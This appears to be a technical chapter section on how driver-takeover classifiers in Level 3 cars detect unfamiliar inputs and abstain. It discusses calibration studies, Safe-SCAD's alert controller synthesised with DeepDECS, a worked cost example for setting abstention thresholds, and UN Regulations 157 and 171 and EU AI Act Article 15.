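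## Handling unfamiliar inputs once the classifier is in use

However a developer trains a takeover classifier, it will eventually receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. An ordinary classifier must still pick one of its categories. A safer system detects that the input is unfamiliar and abstains (withholds its prediction), and the car then behaves as if the driver might not respond.

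### Signs that an input is unfamiliar

The simplest sign is distance from the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated, a system can compute

*d*² = Σ ((*x*_j − average of input *j*) / standard deviation of input *j*)²

and abstain when *d*² exceeds a level that only 1% of familiar drivers reach. This total can hide a single odd reading. With 21 independent, normally distributed inputs, the 1% level is 38.9. A driver whose pupils are 4 standard deviations wider than average, perhaps because it is night, adds 16 to the total, but the other 20 inputs add only about 20. The sum stays below the alarm level about 70% of the time. A separate range check on each input would flag this driver. No distance measure can register a condition that the sensors don't record, such as rain in DeepTake's case.

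Ensemble disagreement is another sign that an input is unfamiliar. The developer trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares their answers. The networks usually agree where the training data determines the answer and often disagree where it does not. But networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake.

A system can also abstain when the classifier's confidence is low. However, developers calibrate confidence on familiar data, and it may not be accurate on unfamiliar data. In the linear example with weights of 0.5 and 3.0, a faulty sensor that moves the heavily weighted input by 5 standard deviations changes the score by 15. If the score was zero before the fault, the usual conversion to a probability would then give more than 99.9999% confidence.

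Finally, the system can abstain unless the input lies in a region where a verifier has proved that the label stays constant. Such regions cover so little of the input space that the system might abstain on most ordinary drivers. A version that needs less computation checks whether small changes to the current input would alter the label, wherever it lies. Passing this check is weak evidence that the input is familiar, because an input far from all the training data can also be far from the decision boundary.

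### How a shortcut hides an unfamiliar input

The two-cue classifier shows how all these checks can fail at once. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated in training, where the shortcut agrees with the outcome 95% of the time, but the shortcut is uninformative in the new setting.

| Cues | Confidence | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99% | 99% | 80% |
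| Disagree | 83% | 83% | 20% |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts every input in the new setting, including those where the classifier is wrong four times out of five. Measuring an input's distance from the training data doesn't help, because all four combinations of the two cues occur in that data. The members of an ensemble trained on it would learn the same weights, so disagreement between them wouldn't reveal the errors either.

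Distance between a neural network's internal representations can be even less informative than distance between raw measurements. If a network has learned to rely only on a driver's hands, it may represent a sleeping driver with empty hands almost the same way as an alert driver with empty hands, even though their raw gaze data would be obviously different.

One remedy is to add a second classifier that never receives the suspected shortcut as an input. In the example, the two classifiers disagree on 23% of inputs in training conditions and on 50% in the new setting. A single disagreement proves little, but over 100 independent inputs the count would rise from about 23 to about 50, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. The check can be done without records of how drivers actually responded, but someone has to suspect the right cue.

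### Overconfident driver-observation models

A classifier's confidence is often unreliable even on familiar activities. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (Roitberg, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested two video networks, P3D and I3D, on Drive&Act, a dataset of 34 activities inside a car. It measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

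They then tried two corrections. Temperature scaling divides all the network's scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. The team's own method, CARING, uses a small extra network to set that number separately for each video clip. Neither correction changes which activity the network predicts.

| Calibration error on test data | P3D, all activities | I3D, all activities | P3D, rare activities | I3D, rare activities |
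|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21.1% | 16.0% | 37.3% | 43.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4% | 8.6% | 21.1% | 32.4% |
| CARING | 5.3% | 6.0% | 19.9% | 23.6% |

The rare activities are the less frequent half of the 34. One of them, taking a laptop from a backpack, has 19 examples, while sitting still has 2,797. Even after the best correction, confidence on rare activities was off by 20 to 24 points, and it could be further off on an activity missing from the data.

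For a classifier with two outcomes, temperature scaling also leaves the order of inputs by confidence unchanged. A system that abstains on the least confident 5% of inputs therefore abstains on the same ones before and after scaling. Scaling makes a threshold such as 0.9 meaningful on familiar data, but it does not make the classifier better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. CARING can change the confidence order because it scales each input differently.

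A confidence check can also miss the errors that matter most. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, tested a classifier that predicts whether a mobile robot is on a collision course. They used 49,000 simulated inputs and a calibrated confidence threshold of 0.8. Their counts give an accuracy of 95% on the inputs that passed the check and 56% on the rest, but most of that difference comes from false alarms. The classifier correctly identified 93% of the actual collision courses that passed the check and 89% of those that failed. Of the 533 collision courses it missed, 180 (34%) passed the check.

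### How Safe-SCAD turns a prediction into an alert

The same paper describes Safe-SCAD's controller, which receives predictions from a network with DeepTake's design. The network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. For each prediction, one check tests whether the calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and another tests whether changing the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05 could change the label. The prediction and the two results determine which of three alerts (visual, acoustic and haptic) the car issues.

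The controller is therefore a lookup table with 12 entries, one for each pairing of the three predicted states with the four combinations of check results. Each entry holds one of eight alert combinations. An "attentive" prediction that passes both checks might trigger no alert, while the same prediction with low confidence might trigger a light. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes the aim as acting confidently on trustworthy predictions and conservatively on the others.

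*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* proposes relying on regions verified in advance. The 2024 version instead checks robustness around the current input. This is easier to run on any input, but it no longer tests whether the driver resembles anyone in the data.

Calinescu and colleagues' method, DeepDECS, fills in the table in three stages. It starts by running the network on a test set and counting its errors separately for each combination of check results. For a true driver state *k*, predicted state *k*′ and check results *v*, it estimates

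*p*(*k*′, *v* | *k*) = (test inputs in state *k* with prediction *k*′ and results *v*) / (all test inputs in state *k*)

Next, the engineers write a Markov chain, a model that lists the possible states of the car and driver and the probability of moving from each state to the next. In this first version, the car always has the driver's true state. A program then multiplies the probability of each change in driver state by the matching *p*, so that the controller in the model receives only the prediction and the check results.

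The last stage searched for good tables. With 12 entries and eight options for each, there are about 69 billion possible tables, too many to test them all. A genetic algorithm generated up to 200,000 candidates, and a program called a probabilistic model checker calculated each one's expected risk and driver nuisance over a 45-minute trip. Risk had to be at most 100 and nuisance at most 6,000, on scales the team defined. The search kept a table that met these limits unless it found another that was better on one measure and no worse on the other.

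### What the guarantee covers

In the model, a chosen table is guaranteed to keep expected risk and expected nuisance within those limits. These are averages over many trips, so an individual trip can exceed the limits.

The data came from the DeepTake simulator study, with 25% kept for testing. A baseline that treated every prediction as correct produced no controller that met both limits. Adding the confidence check gave much better trade-offs than adding the robustness check, and using both was barely better than using confidence alone. The two checks together took 110 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop. All these comparisons were calculated on the Markov chain. No drivers received the alerts, so the comparisons don't show whether the alerts would have worked.

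Calinescu and colleagues say their main assumption is that the test set represents the operational design domain. Their test set comes from young drivers on one sunny simulated highway. As an example of a violated assumption, they describe a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. They recommend monitoring that restarts the process with new data when conditions change. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) addresses the related problem of producing a new controller while a robot is operating.

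This assumption also limits the paper's theorem that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. If a check is useless, the search selects a controller that ignores it, and if the check is reliably wrong, the search selects one that does the opposite of what it indicates. Both work only if the check behaves in the car as it did on the test set. In the two-cue example, a table that relies on predictions made with 83% confidence becomes harmful once only 20% of them are right.

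Another strong assumption in the Markov chain is that prediction errors are independent. The chain draws a new error at random each time it updates the driver's state. If the classifier misses an inattentive driver 10% of the time, the model gives five misses in a row a probability of 1 in 100,000. But real errors often persist. If one driver in ten wears glasses that confuse the eye tracker, the true probability could be close to 1 in 10.

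The chain also needs estimates of how quickly drivers lose attention and how well alerts restore it. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* notes that earlier experiments provide little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

Pooling data from different conditions can make the error estimate wrong for each of them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's heading on a taxiway. The network was 91.25% accurate on bright images and 53.87% accurate on dark ones. If a fifth of the images were dark, the pooled accuracy would be about 84%, which understates accuracy on bright images and greatly overstates it on dark ones. The researchers therefore build a separate error model for each condition and calculate an upper limit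 on the chance of failure, even when the order of conditions is unknown. A team working on driver takeover could do the same for day and night, but it would first need to record drivers at night.

### Choosing when to abstain

An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of abstention. Suppose a fleet drives 6,000 hours in automated mode and issues one takeover request per hour, at a random moment. The classifier assesses the driver once a minute, and the car already alerts the driver when the prediction is "will not respond". At 5,600 of the 6,000 requests, the latest prediction is "will respond", but 119 of those predictions are wrong, so 119 takeovers fail without warning. If the classifier abstains, the car issues an extra alert, which we assume always restores the driver's attention.

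| Abstain when confidence is below | Added alerts per hour | Missed takeovers avoided | Missed takeovers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0 | 0 | 119 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 30 | 89 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 60 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 95 | 24 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 12,000 alerts over the 6,000 hours and avoids 30 more missed takeovers, which is 400 extra alerts for each one avoided. Raising it again to 0.95 adds about 860 alerts for each further missed takeover avoided. If the developer judges a missed takeover to be as bad as 600 extra alerts, 0.90 is the best of these thresholds.

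The general rule is to abstain when

(1 − confidence) × *q* × *r* × *C* > 1

where *q* is the chance of a request in the next minute, *r* is the chance that an alert works, and *C* is the cost of a missed takeover measured in alerts. With *q* = 1/60, *r* = 1 and *C* = 600, the threshold is 0.90. If only half the alerts work, it falls to 0.80, because each alert buys less safety. Near the end of a motorway, a request becomes almost certain, so *q* rises and the car should abstain much more readily.

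Suppose the threshold stays at 0.90 and some driving takes place in unfamiliar conditions, where 16% of "will respond" predictions are wrong instead of 2%. In the better case, the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold on 40% of these predictions, including most of the wrong ones. In the worse case, a shortcut makes the inputs look familiar, and confidence is as high as usual.

| Share of unfamiliar driving | Confidence falls: added alerts per hour / misses avoided / misses left | Confidence stays high: added alerts per hour / misses avoided / misses left |
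|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 / 60 / 59 | 3.0 / 60 / 59 |
| 20% | 6.9 / 160 / 114 | 3.0 / 58 / 217 |
| 50% | 12.7 / 310 / 198 | 3.0 / 54 / 454 |

When confidence falls, abstention avoids more missed takeovers but triggers many more alerts. At nearly 13 an hour, many drivers would start to ignore them, and the assumption that every alert works would fail. When confidence stays high, the alert rate doesn't change, so an engineer monitoring it would not see that missed takeovers had risen from 59 to 454. A manufacturer therefore also needs to record how drivers respond to real takeover requests and compare their responses with the predictions, separately for each condition.

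### What the car does when the classifier abstains

An alert is the mildest response. If the car can predict that it will reach the edge of its operational design domain, it can also request a takeover earlier. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres per second, so giving the driver 10 more seconds means issuing the request 300 metres sooner. This is possible for a motorway exit on the map, but not for an obstacle the sensors have only just detected.

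Slowing down gives the driver more time in both cases. An obstacle 300 metres ahead is 10 seconds away at 108 km/h and 15 seconds at 72 km/h. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* included speed in its controller for this reason, and balanced risk and nuisance against journey progress. The 2024 controller chooses only alerts.

If the driver still doesn't respond, a Level 3 car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. The Safe-SCAD team argued that DeepTake was accurate enough for their purpose because the car could always fall back on this manoeuvre. But the car may then stop in a motorway lane, so they treat the manoeuvre as a last resort. A car whose classifier abstained throughout every night drive would either alert its driver or stop too often. It would be better to exclude night driving from the operational design domain until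 the developer has data for it.

### Legal requirements

UN Regulation 157, which governs Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. The version adopted in June 2020 covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, or the car can no longer monitor two criteria, it must warn the driver immediately and request a takeover no more than 15 seconds later. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

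These rules fit well with abstention, since a classifier that abstains has not confirmed availability. But manufacturers may choose their own criteria, and the regulation sets no minimum accuracy for a takeover predictor in unfamiliar conditions.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The car must monitor the driver for signs of disengagement, escalate its warnings, and stop if the driver stays unresponsive. It does not have to predict how the driver would respond to a future request.

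Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. They must also be resilient to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. Where appropriate, developers must protect the systems against adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds.

Article 15 applies to cars only indirectly. The Act exempts products covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of its provisions, but requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in other regulated products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Neither date would by itself make Article 15 binding on a takeover classifier in a type-approved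 car.
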